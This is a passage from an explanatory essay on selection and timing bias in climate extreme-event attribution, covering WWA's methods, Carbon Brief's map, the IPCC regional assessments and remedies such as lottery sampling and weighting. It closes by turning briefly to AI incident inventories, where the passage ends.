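Researchers also tend to analyse the place where an event was most extreme. Suppose they monitor S weather stations that vary independently, and study whichever one records the rarest value. If that value has a return period of m years at its own station, the chance that no station has an event that rare in a given year is (1 − 1/m)^S. The return period for an event that rare at any of the stations is therefore

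1 / [1 − (1 − 1/m)^S]

which is close to m/S when m is large. With ten stations, a 100-year event happens at one or another of them about every ten years.

Nearby stations aren't independent, since one heatwave can cover several of them. Miralles and Davison therefore replace S with the number of independent stations that would produce extremes as often as the group does. For Jodhpur and Bikaner that number is about 1.43, so Jodhpur's 51-year event becomes roughly a 36-year event for the pair. The adjustment assumes Miralles and Davison would have done the same analysis if the extreme had occurred at Bikaner. A team willing to study a heatwave anywhere in India would have to count many more stations, and the return period would be even shorter.

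The effect was much larger for Hurricane Harvey's rain, which had a return period of 9,000 years at one station and 800 years for the whole Gulf Coast. To estimate the single-station figure, van Oldenborgh and colleagues pooled 13 stations with more than 80 years of data each, assuming that extreme rain follows the same distribution along that coast. They could still give only a lower bound. An engineer in Houston needs the local figure, while the figure for the whole coast is the relevant one for judging how surprising it is that such a storm struck at all.

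This kind of selection affects the RR less than the return period, as long as the event is rare. If p1 is 1% and p0 is 0.5% at each of ten independent stations, the chances that at least one station has such an event are about 9.6% and 4.9%, and the RR is still close to 2. But if p1 is 10% and p0 is 5% at each of 50 stations, those chances are 99% and 92%, and the RR falls to about 1.08. The probability of the heat at each station still doubles, but at least one of the 50 stations is very likely to have it in either climate.

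Once an event has happened, researchers must decide whether to look for similar events in its immediate neighbourhood or over a wider area. Christiansen (2015), in *The Role of the Selection Problem and Non-Gaussianity in Attribution*, called this choice the selection problem and showed that it seriously affects the attribution result. The paper used European heatwaves as its example and a simple statistical method in place of large climate-model runs.

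Christiansen also found that the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) behaves very differently when the distribution has a heavy tail rather than a thin one like a bell curve's. If warming only shifts the distribution, the factor by which it multiplies an event's probability (the risk ratio, or RR) keeps rising with more extreme events under a bell curve, but eventually falls back towards 1 under a heavy tail. A single extreme that makes the fitted tail heavier can therefore change the RR as well as the return period.

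Timing bias can also spread from one station to its neighbours. Bikaner is closer to Phalodi than Jodhpur is, but its record doesn't include the 2016 extreme, so Miralles and Davison used the relationship between Jodhpur and Bikaner to fill the gap. In the ordinary fit, this carried Jodhpur's jump to Bikaner, while the conditional estimate for Bikaner stayed stable. Their simulations also showed the opposite error, where analysing a neighbour's record alone makes extremes there look too rare if the neighbour didn't have one when the study began.

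Results of this kind depend on how researchers model the links between stations. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) compared models in two simulation studies, and the most reliable probabilities came from one that captured the dependence between stations well.

### WWA's change of practice

To be conservative, World Weather Attribution (WWA) used to leave the trigger event out of its fits. The event still constrained the fit, because a 2020 protocol quoted by Miralles and Davison requires the fitted distribution to give the observed event a probability above zero. This avoids results like the infinite return period for Portland, but it uses only the fact that the event was possible.

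By 2021 the team had changed its mind, and van Oldenborgh and colleagues wrote that a fit can include the event as long as the event's definition doesn't depend on the event itself. They gave the example of a researcher who analyses the long-running Central England Temperature record every year. An extreme year then comes from the same distribution as any other and belongs in the fit. If the researcher instead chooses the region and number of days to make the event look as rare as possible, the extreme comes from a different distribution and should be left out.

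The example is correct, but it describes someone who does the analysis every year whatever happens, whereas WWA does its analyses after disasters. Even if the team had chosen long before the flood to study the wettest three days over a river basin, the flood would still have determined when the record ended. Defining the event class carefully prevents researchers from tailoring it to the event, but it doesn't remove timing bias.

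WWA's use of climate models limits the bias. A simulation doesn't stop when a disaster strikes in the real world, so an RR calculated from simulations has no timing bias of its own. Some bias can still enter through the threshold. Because models are often too warm or too dry, van Oldenborgh and colleagues choose the model's threshold to match the return period estimated from observations rather than the measured rainfall or temperature. If that return period is too short, the model results will describe a milder class of event.

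For many kinds of extreme this hardly matters, because the RR is much the same for milder and more severe events. The hottest day of the year is an exception, since its distribution usually has an upper limit. A temperature just below the limit in today's climate may be above the limit in the old one, in which case p0 is zero and the RR is infinite. The team prefers to call such events extremely unlikely or virtually impossible in the old climate, because an infinite RR depends on assumptions the team can't fully verify.

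Using models also guards against a problem in the observations that is unrelated to the trigger event. In *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) applied WWA's statistical method to a simulation without any rise in greenhouse gases and still found that extremes depended strongly on global temperature, because natural swings such as El Niño affect both. They examined only the observational part of WWA's method and note that WWA also requires evidence from models before it attributes an event to climate change.

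### Guessing the stopping rule

Applying the conditional likelihood requires a value for η, which attribution teams rarely write down before the event, so Miralles and Davison had to infer it. For Jodhpur and Portland they assumed that a yearly maximum at least 4 °C above the 1981 to 2010 average would have prompted a study, because the original study of the Phalodi heatwave had described extreme heat in similar terms.

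They suggest a similar approach for the 2016 Louisiana floods, where the original study reported rainfall in places of more than three times the average yearly maximum. This works only if the researchers would have chosen that multiple before they saw the flood.

For the Vargas disaster, Miralles and Davison used the 100-year level calculated from the first two decades of data. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* used 282 millimetres in a day, because that was the largest two-day total previously reported. Both choices are reasonable, and nothing in the record shows which is closer to the truth.

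The choice of threshold can make a large difference. On the Lune, it could lie anywhere between the 1995 and 2015 peaks. As Barlow and colleagues raised it across that range, the estimated 200-year flow fell and its confidence interval became 14 times narrower. A flow only just above the threshold suggests a short tail, so setting η close to the observed flood gives a reassuringly low and apparently precise estimate.

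No single value of η reproduces WWA's actual criteria, because they mostly measure harm to people and not the weather itself. The same temperature might kill hundreds of people in one city and few in another with better housing. Barlow and colleagues add that a long run of fairly high values, or high values in many places at once, could also prompt an analysis, and their method doesn't cover either case.

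Miralles and Davison recommend trying several plausible rules and checking how much the results change. They leave a fuller analysis, with different thresholds and lengths of historical record, to future work.

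## How lopsided is the published climate record?

Even if researchers corrected every study for the bias introduced by the event that prompted it, the studies together would still cover an uneven selection of extremes. In the largest tally of results, findings that climate change made an extreme worse outnumber findings that it made one milder by almost ten to one. Selection explains part of that imbalance, though the tally can't show how much. Evidence that doesn't depend on which disasters were studied shows that extreme heat and heavy rain have increased, but it gives much weaker support for a general increase in droughts, river floods and storms.

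### Carbon Brief's map

Carbon Brief, a British news site on climate science and policy, keeps the tally as an interactive map. McSweeney and Tandon (2024) explain in *Mapped* how they compile it. The March 2026 update covers 967 events and trends from 819 studies, up from 744 entries from 617 studies in the November 2024 edition. The update's introduction mentions more than 900 studies and doesn't explain the difference.

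| Effect of climate change | Share, November 2024 | Share, March 2026 | Entries, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More severe or more likely | 74% | 77% | 743 |
| Less severe or less likely | 9% | 8% | 76 |
| No influence found | 10% | 8% | 81 |
| Inconclusive | 7% | 7% | 67 |

The Carbon Brief team searches Scopus, a database of scientific papers, for studies. An AI tool screens the results first, and people check the shortlist. The team then compares the result with other databases and adds rapid studies from World Weather Attribution (WWA) and two other British groups. The team includes only work published in English and leaves out brief or rolling assessments.

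Some entries on the map cover long-term trends rather than single events, and some events have several entries because several teams studied them. The Russian heat wave of 2010, for example, appears once as more likely because of climate change and once as showing no human influence. However, a 2025 study that systematically covered 213 heat waves was not split into an entry for each one, because the team thought that would skew the database. If it had been, heat would make up about 40% of the map instead of 27%.

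The map also counts every increase equally. Its entries include Mexico's 2024 heat wave, which WWA found to be about 35 times more likely because of warming, and Hurricanes Ivan and Katrina, for which a study estimated 6 to 8% more rain. The 77% is therefore a share of findings and doesn't measure the typical risk ratio (RR). McSweeney and Tandon warn that their figures don't represent all extreme weather, since scientists have studied only a small fraction of it.

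The newest entries are more lopsided than the older ones. The map gained 223 entries between the two editions, and the percentages imply that about 86% of these were increases, assuming the team reclassified few older entries. One possible reason is that the signal has grown. Clarke, Otto and Harrington (2026) note in *Emerging evidence of anthropogenic influence on weather extremes at the regional scale* that most studies from 2021 to 2024 used better methods than earlier studies and looked at events in a warmer climate. Stronger selection would also raise the share of increases, and the totals aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

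### Heat, cold and storms

The map has 261 entries on heat and 69 on cold, snow and ice. In his Breakthrough Institute essay, Patrick Brown counted 205 studies of extreme heat and 57 of winter weather in the 2024 edition, and called the imbalance a clear example of choice bias.

The gap is weaker evidence of choice bias than it looks, because occurrence bias also widens it. Suppose temperatures somewhere follow a bell curve, and the hottest 1% and coldest 1% of readings before warming counted as extreme. If warming then shifts the whole curve up by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), 3.4% of readings will be above the old hot threshold and 0.24% below the old cold one. A researcher who studied every one of these extremes would have about 14 hot ones for each cold one, even with no preference for heat.

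That ratio isn't a realistic benchmark, because people judge cold by what they are used to, so a cold snap that would once have been ordinary can still make the news and prompt a study. But the benchmark does mean that a ratio of about four to one can't by itself show that researchers preferred heat.

The shortage of cold studies also can't explain most of the overall imbalance. If the map had 192 more cold entries, enough to match the number of heat entries, and all 192 showed a decrease, increases would still make up 64% of all entries and decreases 23%.

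Brown's better example is extratropical cyclones, the large low-pressure systems that bring most of the dramatic weather outside the tropics. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which expects the number of these storms with intense winds to fall sharply in the Northern Hemisphere as the climate warms. Few attribution studies cover these storms, so this good news rarely enters the record.

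Researchers may avoid these storms because they are hard to study, not because the answer would be unwelcome. A chart in the National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026) ranks kinds of extreme by how well scientists understand them and how confidently they can attribute single events. Extratropical cyclones rank well below heat on both scales, according to VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*, a condensed version of the report. The record therefore favours the hazards most directly tied to warming, where scientists also expect the clearest changes, and it would do so even if researchers had no preference about the results.

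### Rich regions and poor ones

Europe, northern America, Australia and New Zealand have about a seventh of the world's people and 46% of the entries on the map. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, central and southern Asia, northern Africa and western Asia have more than half of the world's people and 17% of the entries. The first group has about ten times as many entries per person as the second. India, which is in the second group, has 15 entries.

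The pattern depends partly on where the scientists are. China has 162 entries, or 17% of the map, about 80% of them published in the past five years. Members of WWA now question whether more studies of well-covered hazards add much. In *The added value of yet another attribution study*, Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2026) say the evidence is already sufficient for cases such as extreme heat in Europe or India and heavy rain in Ireland or China, while researchers have largely neglected small island states.

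Poor weather records can stop a study from starting or leave it inconclusive. *Big Temps, Big Storms, and Climate Change*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that long-term datasets are often more readily available in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries. A climate model that reproduces the local weather badly causes a similar problem, because the team can't reliably simulate what that weather would be like without warming.

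Friederike Otto and another group of colleagues described these obstacles in 2020, in *Challenges to Understanding Extreme Weather Changes in Lower Income Countries*. *Unequal evidence and impacts, limits to adaptation* (2025), World Weather Attribution's review of the year, shows that the obstacles remain. Many of the group's studies that year concerned heavy rain in the Global South, where data gaps and models developed mainly for the Global North repeatedly prevented confident conclusions.

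WWA's 22 studies that year included 17 positive findings, or 77%. This matches Carbon Brief's figure but doesn't confirm it, because Carbon Brief's map includes WWA's studies and both collections favour events that did a lot of damage. The 17 positive findings cover only 11% of the 157 events that met WWA's criteria, so the share of those events that warming worsened could be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

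The share of inconclusive results differs more, at 23% for WWA in 2025 and 7% on the map. Publication bias could explain this gap, since an academic with poor data may drop a project that WWA would have finished and put online. But the WWA figure comes from only 22 studies, and WWA took on unusually difficult cases that year.

Heat waves in Africa often go unrecorded. In *Reconciling theory with the reality of African heatwaves* (2020), Luke Harrington and Otto pointed out that the main international disaster database listed only two heat waves in sub-Saharan Africa since 1900, with 71 deaths between them. It listed 83 in Europe over about 40 years, with more than 140,000 deaths. Africa has extreme heat too, but few governments there count the deaths it causes.

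These gaps carry over into research that builds on attribution studies. *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change* uses such studies to estimate a worldwide cost, and lists among its limitations that there are few studies from lower-income countries and none of several important types of event.

### Does selection explain the gap with the IPCC?

Brown's essay, published in January 2025 by an advocacy think tank, begins by comparing Carbon Brief's 2024 map with the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The map showed more increases than decreases in ten of its twelve categories of event. On Brown's reading, the IPCC found more extreme heat and less extreme cold, but no globally coherent trend in inland flooding, a mixed picture for drought, and no clear long-term increase in tropical cyclones or severe thunderstorms. He concludes that selection accounts for a large part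 of the difference. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws the same contrast with the IPCC.

Selection could produce an imbalance as large as the one on the map, but it would have to be strong. In the National Academies' invented climate of 100 event classes, where extremes had not increased overall, occurrence bias produced two findings of increase for each decrease. The ratio on Carbon Brief's map is 9.8 to one. To reach that without any overall increase, warming would have to multiply or divide the odds by about ten instead of two, or researchers would have to be about five times as likely to study and publish increases as decreases. Both are possible, since attribution studies of heat waves do report RRs above ten and several preferences can add up. Settling the dispute therefore requires outside evidence as well as the ratio.

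That evidence goes against Brown on temperature. He argues that the fall in extreme cold balances the rise in extreme heat, so that temperature extremes are not substantially more frequent or intense overall. This may be roughly right for intensity, since a simple shift makes hot extremes hotter and cold extremes milder by the same number of degrees. It is wrong for frequency, because hot extremes can become many times more common, while cold extremes can at most disappear. In the bell-curve example, the combined share of readings beyond the two thresholds rises from 2% to about 3.6%.

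Brown also relies on an IPCC table of when the effect of climate change emerges from natural variability. Its cells are blank for the historical period for river floods, heavy rain, several kinds of drought, tropical cyclones and other hazards. But as he explains, a blank cell can mean either that no change is yet detectable or that evidence is lacking. Emergence is also a demanding test. If the yearly chance of a flood doubles from 1% to 2% (an RR of 2), the chance of at least one in 50 years rises from 39% to 64%. No one could detect that change from one river's record.

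Detecting a change in heavy rain depends heavily on the choice of test. The same IPCC assessment concluded, with high confidence, that heavy rain had become more frequent and intense since the 1950s over most land with enough data. Pooling data from many stations can reveal a change that can't be detected at any one of them.

The IPCC's regional maps are probably the fairest comparison with the tallies, because they include a result for every inhabited region, whether or not it had suffered a famous disaster. The IPCC divided the world into 45 regions and judged how each hazard had changed since the 1950s.

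| Hazard | Increase | Decrease | Low agreement | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot extremes | 41 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy rain | 19 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Drought affecting farms and ecosystems | 12 | 1 | 28 | 4 |

For heat, these results are as one-sided as any on Carbon Brief's map. For heavy rain, all the regions with a result point the same way, but more than half of the regions have none. For drought, the evidence conflicts in most regions, so the overall 77% is a very poor guide. Drought is also the hazard where Brown's case is strongest, and his own test used simulated droughts. The IPCC's maps aren't completely free of selection bias, since they draw on published research, including some attribution studies.

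Attribution scientists mostly accept that no one should pool the studies to measure extremes in general, but they reject the idea that the case for worsening extremes depends on the pool. James Hurrell, who chaired the National Academies' 2026 committee, said that scientists have now clearly detected a human influence on extreme heat, heavy rain and combined hot and dry events, according to Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*. The committee's report calls the effect on extreme heat and rainfall "direct and well-understood", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026). The IPCC's evidence is also strongest for these hazards. Neither statement justifies treating 77% as a measurement of extremes in general.

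The 2016 committee discussed selection bias at length, and its news release, reprinted in Eurasia Review's *Extreme Weather Events In Context Of Climate Change*, recommended choosing events by objective criteria to reduce it. Neither the National Academies release for the 2026 report nor VX News's condensed version mentions selection bias. The closest recommendations are that programmes producing rapid studies undergo periodic peer review, partly to identify neglected types of event, and that funders invest in data and expertise where both are scarce. These would fill some gaps in the record but would not reduce occurrence bias.

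### Could the studies themselves be slanted?

The record might also be lopsided because teams used inconsistent methods, each choosing the data and definitions that gave the most striking result. Oliver Angélil and colleagues tested something close to this in 2017, in *An Independent Assessment of Anthropogenic Attribution Statements for Recent Extreme Temperature and Rainfall Events*. They reanalysed most of the events in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*'s yearly collections, using one method and one set of models and observations.

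Their results broadly agreed with the published ones for temperature but differed for a number of rainfall events. They found no sign that the variety of methods had introduced a systematic bias across the collection. This is good evidence that the heat findings don't depend on each team's choice of methods, but the rainfall findings call for more caution. The comparison doesn't test for selection bias, because it used the same events that the original teams had chosen.

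Brown gives an example of a slant that a common method wouldn't necessarily remove. A 2024 study by Daniel Gilford and colleagues at Climate Central, an American climate communication group, concluded that warmer seas had strengthened recent hurricanes by about one category. It estimated how strong each hurricane would have been over a cooler ocean. That approach is legitimate for a storm that has already formed, but it leaves out the evidence that warming may reduce the number of hurricanes. The main results also omitted changes in wind and humidity that weaken storms. Including some of these changes in a side calculation reduced the effect on wind speed by more than a third.

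He adds that funders and researchers in the field often want to support climate lawsuits or raise public concern. Such motives make bias more plausible but do not show how large it is, and an advocacy think tank has motives too. His account of his own work is stronger evidence, though it is one researcher's experience. He says that choice bias and publication bias shaped a wildfire study he published in *Nature* in 2023.

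### Gaps that may hide large increases

Most of the missing studies so far would make the record less alarming. Studies of missing heat waves in the tropics would probably make it more alarming. Temperatures there vary less from year to year than they do in Europe, so the same warming takes them further outside their usual range.

Suppose two places each warm by 1 °C, and each used to have a 1% yearly chance of extreme heat. Where temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the chance rises to 3.4%, an RR of about 3. Where the standard deviation is 0.5 °C, it rises to 37%, an RR of 37. European temperatures tend to vary more than African ones, so a record full of European heat waves and short of African ones will tend to understate how much warming has changed the odds of extreme heat for people in general.

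The few tropical heat waves that WWA has studied fit this pattern. When the team revisited earlier cases, including heat in the Amazon and in Burkina Faso and Mali, it found that such events had become almost ten times more likely since 2015, after only 0.3 °C of further global warming. WWA had studied these heat waves because they happened, so they may not be typical either.

The argument doesn't extend to every hazard in poor countries. On Carbon Brief's map, 36 of the 61 entries for sub-Saharan Africa (59%) are increases, compared with 75% for Europe. One of the decreases is the Okavango floods of 2009 to 2011 in southern Africa, where warming had made high floods less likely by increasing evaporation. Better rainfall records in Africa might reveal more decreases as well as more increases.

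Some estimates of warming's effect may also be too low for events that researchers have already studied. In *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, Mann (2026) argues that warming weakens the summer jet stream, the band of high-altitude wind that steers weather systems, so heat and rain stay in one place for longer. He and his colleagues found that the wave pattern responsible had become three times as frequent over the past half century. Climate models reproduce this pattern poorly, so he thinks attribution studies "almost certainly" underestimate the effect of warming on persistent summer extremes.

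The National Academies committee was more cautious, and wrote that no one had yet definitively linked these changes in the jet stream to human-made warming. Mann is defending his own research, and attributes the committee's caution partly to political pressure, for which he offers little evidence. His claim that the models miss this mechanism is separate and easier to check. If he is right, the RRs for some of the best-known heat waves, including those in Europe in 2003 and the Pacific Northwest in 2021, are too low, and studying more events with the same models would repeat the error.

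## Can a representative climate estimate be recovered?

The missing studies could make the climate record look either more or less alarming. Unless we assume something about what they would have found, we can conclude very little from the existing studies. A better estimate needs either a known way of choosing which disasters to study or a method that doesn't start from disasters.

### How much 22 studies can settle

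In its 22 studies for 2025, World Weather Attribution (WWA) found that climate change had worsened 17 of the 157 events that met its criteria. It reached no conclusion on five others and didn't study the remaining 135.

If warming worsened none of the other 140 events, the share it worsened is 17/157, or 11%. If it worsened all of them, the share is 100%. Statisticians call these no-assumption bounds. They hold whatever reasons the team had for its choices, provided the 17 positive findings are correct.

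The gap between the bounds equals the share of events without an answer, which here is 140/157, or 89 percentage points. Even if WWA had studied 100 of the events and reached a clear answer for each, the gap would still be 57/157, or 36 points.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. RTÉ's *Climate extremes disproportionately hit poor communities* divides the 157 events into 49 floods, 49 heat waves, 38 storms, 11 wildfires, seven droughts and three cold spells. If warming worsened every heat wave and none of the cold spells, it worsened at least 49 of the 157 events (31%) and at most 154 (98%). The assumption about heat waves is fairly safe, but the general evidence is weaker for the remaining 105 floods, storms, wildfires and droughts.

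### A fixed rule and a lottery

The most direct remedy is to write down the trigger rule in advance and study every event that meets it. Hunches and media interest then can't influence which qualifying events are studied. The obstacle is the workload, since this would take 157 studies a year, about seven times as many as WWA managed in 2025.

A random sample would be much cheaper. If WWA had picked its 22 events by lottery, ordinary sampling theory would apply. The finding of 17 out of 22 would give an estimate of 77%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 90%, for the share of all 157 events that a WWA study would find warming had worsened. The same number of studies gives a far narrower range than 11% to 100%, because the lottery makes the chance of selection known. (The true share could be higher than the estimate, since warming may also have worsened some of the inconclusive cases.)

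A lottery would sometimes pick a flood that drew little public interest and miss one that made headlines. This is a drawback for a team that wants to inform public debate, but the team could choose some of its studies by lottery and the rest as it does now.

Even a perfect sample of events that meet a selection rule represents only those events. If the rule requires 100 deaths, a storm that hits a city with good shelters may be excluded, while an identical storm elsewhere is included. The sample also contains only events that happened, so its average risk ratio (RR) would still be too high as an estimate for extremes in general.

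### Weighting the studies

A team that mixes lottery picks with deliberate choices can correct for the mixture by inverse-probability weighting. Each study counts for 1/π events, where π is the chance that the team would select that event. With N qualifying events, and y set to 1 if warming worsened an event and 0 if it didn't, the estimate is

share worsened = Σ(y/π) / N

where the sum covers the studied events only.

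Suppose 100 events qualify, 40 in places with heavy news coverage and 60 elsewhere. The team draws half of the first group and a tenth of the second. It finds that warming worsened 18 of the 20 events in the well-covered places and 3 of the 6 elsewhere. The raw share is 21/26, or 81%. But each event studied in the first group represents two events and each in the second represents ten, so the weighted estimate is 18 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 66 of the 100 events, or 66%.

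The correction makes the estimate less stable. If one of the six studies from neglected places had found the opposite, the estimate would have changed by ten percentage points.

It also requires knowing π, which WWA doesn't, because no one assigns a probability to the choices made at its weekly meeting. An analyst could estimate π from past decisions, using each event's country, hazard and death toll. That works only if the analyst has recorded everything that affects both the choice and the result. If the team tends to pick floods where it suspects an influence of warming, and its suspicions are often right, the weights won't correct for this.

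Weighting also requires π to be above zero, so it cannot represent a region where missing rainfall data rules out every study, or a class of event that warming has almost eliminated.

Weighting can in principle also undo occurrence bias where events still occur. That bias comes from weighting classes of events by p1 instead of p0, so multiplying each study's weight by p0/p1, which is 1/RR, removes it. In an average year of the National Academies committee's invented climate, the three studies have RRs of 2, 2 and 0.5, so their weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The weighted average RR is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, which is correct for that climate.

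With real studies, this would be as fragile as averaging FARs, because one very rare event could dominate the result and a small error in its RR would greatly change its weight.

### Counting every place

Another approach is to calculate the change everywhere, not only where an extreme event prompted a study. In *Anthropogenic contribution to the global occurrence of heavy precipitation and hot extremes*, Fischer and Knutti (2015) did this for hot days and for days of heavy rain or snow over land. They used simulations from 25 climate models to compare how often each place passed a high threshold with and without warming, and they counted places where nothing newsworthy had happened the same as any other.

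The table gives the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) for all hot or wet extremes taken together, and the RR each FAR implies.

| Global warming | Hot extremes due to warming | Implied RR | Wet extremes due to warming | Implied RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 °C (the level in 2015) | 75% | 4 | 18% | 1.2 |
| 2 °C | 96% | 25 | 40% | 1.7 |

The threshold was the level that a place exceeds on one day in 1,000, or about once in three years. Beth Mole of Science News reported that this frequency applied to the pre-industrial climate, while Scientific American's *Global Warming Brews Weird Weather* applied it to the present one.

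The choice affects the share of extremes attributed to warming. For two places with RRs of 2 and 10, warming accounts for 83% of the extremes if both thresholds have the same p0, because the total has risen sixfold, but 70% if they have the same p1. Mole's version fits better with the study's other comparisons, which measure each warmer climate against the pre-industrial one. By that version, an extreme that used to occur on one day in 1,000 now occurs on about one in 250, and would occur about nine times a year at 2 °C.

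Days like these are much milder than most disasters. Fischer and Knutti found that the share due to warming was largest for the rarest extremes, so 75% may be too low for severe heat. Applying that figure to a list of deadly heat waves would be wrong anyway, because deaths depend on housing and warnings as well as temperature.

The global figures also depend heavily on the models. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, welcomed the global perspective but told Scientific American that none of the models handled rain and snow realistically. Erich Fischer in effect replies that the models agree well with the extremes observed over recent decades. In Sonnenseite's *More than half of hot extremes due to climate change*, a reprint of his article, he concedes that they only approximate thunderstorms and have trouble with long-lasting areas of high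 pressure, which often bring heat waves. Hail and tornadoes are too small for the models to simulate.

Dropping the trigger therefore removes occurrence bias but not type bias, because the calculation covers every place but only the hazards that models can reproduce. It still fills an important gap, because the share of hot and wet extremes due to warming was highest in the tropics and many island states, and single-event studies have neglected many of these places.

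### Attribution every day

*A multi-method framework for global real-time climate attribution* (Gilford, Pershing and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do the calculation every day, without anyone choosing events. The American group Climate Central uses this method for a daily temperature map called the Climate Shift Index.

The framework uses three methods to estimate how likely a given day's high temperature is at each place, in today's climate and in a pre-industrial one. The first shifts the whole range of past observed temperatures according to how the local median has changed with global warming. The second allows hot and cool days to shift by different amounts. The third compares climate-model simulations with and without human influence.

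Gilford and colleagues first looked at temperatures that each place would have exceeded on only 1% of days before industrialisation. On more than 56% of the world's land, such heat had become at least twice as likely by all three methods. On more than half of tropical land, it had become at least five times as likely.

These results use a fixed threshold at every place. This matters because an average of daily RRs would still have occurrence bias, even if it included every day and every place. Suppose that a third of days used to be warm and two thirds cool, and that warming has swapped those shares. Warm days then have an RR of 2 and cool days an RR of 0.5. The average RR over a year of daily readings is 1.5, although the year has no more days than before.

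Users of the index can also reintroduce selection bias, for example if news outlets quote it only during heat waves. The method suits temperature far better than rainfall. Gilford and colleagues warn against applying it to rainfall without changes, because rainfall depends strongly on regional winds and doesn't simply shift with global average temperature.

The European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service plans to make attribution routine, and intends to publish its first results by the end of 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It has about €2.5 million over three years and plans two assessments a month, each within a week of an extreme event. *Copernicus Operational Extreme Event Monitoring and Attribution Service* (McCarthy, Philip and colleagues, 2026) describes an office spread across four European weather services, with a global scope but a European focus.

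A permanent office with stable methods should make results easier to compare. But each assessment will still begin with an extreme that has just happened, and 24 assessments a year is barely more than WWA completed in 2025. If the office also listed every event that met its criteria but wasn't studied, outsiders could at least calculate bounds. The planned web tool for exploring trends in extremes through maps and time series comes closest to a representative record, since it doesn't depend on a disaster to prompt it.

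Using one method everywhere doesn't guarantee accuracy. Otto and colleagues report that the choice of dataset often changes an attribution result more than the definition of the event does, particularly for temperature. If a service relies on one flawed dataset, the same error will affect all its results, and averaging won't remove it.

### A systematic method on a partial list

In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) tried to study all 226 heat waves from 2000 to 2023 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database kept at the University of Louvain in Belgium. EM-DAT had recorded them because they caused many casualties or large losses, or because a government declared an emergency or asked for international help.

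For each heat wave, the team took the dates and area from the database and averaged the temperature over them. It then used observations and climate models to estimate how global warming had changed the probability of an average that high. Because the boundaries came from the database, the team could not adjust them to make an event look rarer.

The team dropped nine heat waves because the statistical model fitted them poorly, three because a test did not establish that global temperature contributed to them, and one for a reason related to a later part of the study. Warming had made all the remaining 213 hotter and more likely. About a quarter had become at least 10,000 times more likely. The smallest increase in likelihood was 22%, for a heat wave in India in 2006.

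Removing events because a link with warming couldn't be shown is a mild form of selection, but it hardly matters here, since the no-assumption bounds for the 226 heat waves are 94% and 100%. These bounds are much narrower than WWA's 11% to 100% because nearly every event on the list was studied.

The list of 226 heat waves is geographically unrepresentative. Only nine of them, or 4%, were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, which have more than a quarter of the world's people. Quilcaille and colleagues point this out and call for more complete reporting.

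Analysing each event carefully cannot correct for an unrepresentative list of events. Suppose that two halves of the world have equally many heat waves, with an RR of 10 in one half and 40 in the other, so the true average is 25. If 96% of the listed heat waves come from the first half, a team that analyses every entry perfectly will get an average of about 11.

The list also makes trends hard to interpret. The median RR was about 20 for heat waves from 2000 to 2009 and about 200 for those from 2010 to 2019. Between those decades, the number of heat waves in the analysis fell from 78 to 54 even though the world warmed. It then rose to 81 in the four years from 2020 to 2023. Changes in reporting probably explain part of that pattern. If the mix of countries also changed, some of the tenfold rise in the median could be due to which events were listed rather than to the climate. Quilcaille and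 colleagues caution that natural variability also strongly affects the trend.

They mainly wanted to trace the heat waves to the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers, partly for use in court. An incomplete list of heat waves matters less for that purpose, because a claimant needs a result for only one. But people in countries whose heat waves were never recorded in the database have no result to cite.

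The list could soon get worse because EM-DAT has lost its main funder. The database needs only about €300,000 a year, and 90% of its funding came from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. In March 2026, four climate scientists published an open letter asking other governments, development banks and philanthropists to fund it, and more than 4,000 academics and students have signed. Dunne (2026) reported in *EM-DAT* that by late May the database's director, Niko Speybroeck, had received some "positive signals" but no written commitment.

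If the database closes, researchers will have to rely more on national records. Dewald van Niekerk, who studies disasters in South Africa and helped write the letter, told Dunne that not all African governments can compile such records, and that the existing ones are too fragmented to compare. Missing entries would probably be hardest to add later for the countries that have the fewest now.

### Changes in extremes or causes of disasters

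Fischer and Knutti's calculation and Gilford and colleagues' fixed-threshold maps estimate how extremes have changed overall. Reto Knutti told Pidcock (2015, *Human activity responsible for three out of four heat extremes, study finds*) that this global view suits reinsurers, large countries and people concerned with food security, because they care about total damage wherever it occurs.

A lottery among qualifying disasters, a weighted set of studies and the EM-DAT analysis all address what role warming played in disasters that people suffered. That is the more useful question for a relief agency or for a government deciding who should pay for the damage.

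The two answers can differ and both be correct. If warming doubles the chance of a downpour over a valley with good flood defences, that change belongs in the global calculation but may never produce a disaster. If a city spreads across a flood plain, a downpour that would once have done little harm can put the city on a disaster list, even if warming has not changed the odds of that rain.

Myles Allen, who first proposed attribution studies, told Pidcock that the next step was to model how warming had changed the actual damage and compile "a global inventory of harm". To measure the total effect of warming, that inventory would have to include harm that warming prevented, such as damage from the snowmelt floods that England no longer has. A disaster database can't supply those entries, so they would have to come from models.

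## What gets an AI failure into the record, and what does a rising count mean?

AI researchers already keep inventories of harm like the one Myles Allen wanted for the climate. Both list only harm that happened, so the AI inventories omit crashes that driverless cars avoided. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a full account would subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing other causes of harm.

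The inventories also leave out how often people used the systems. The best-known yearly count of incidents rose by more than half in both 2024 and 2025, but such a count can rise even while the systems become safer to use.

### How three collections admit a case

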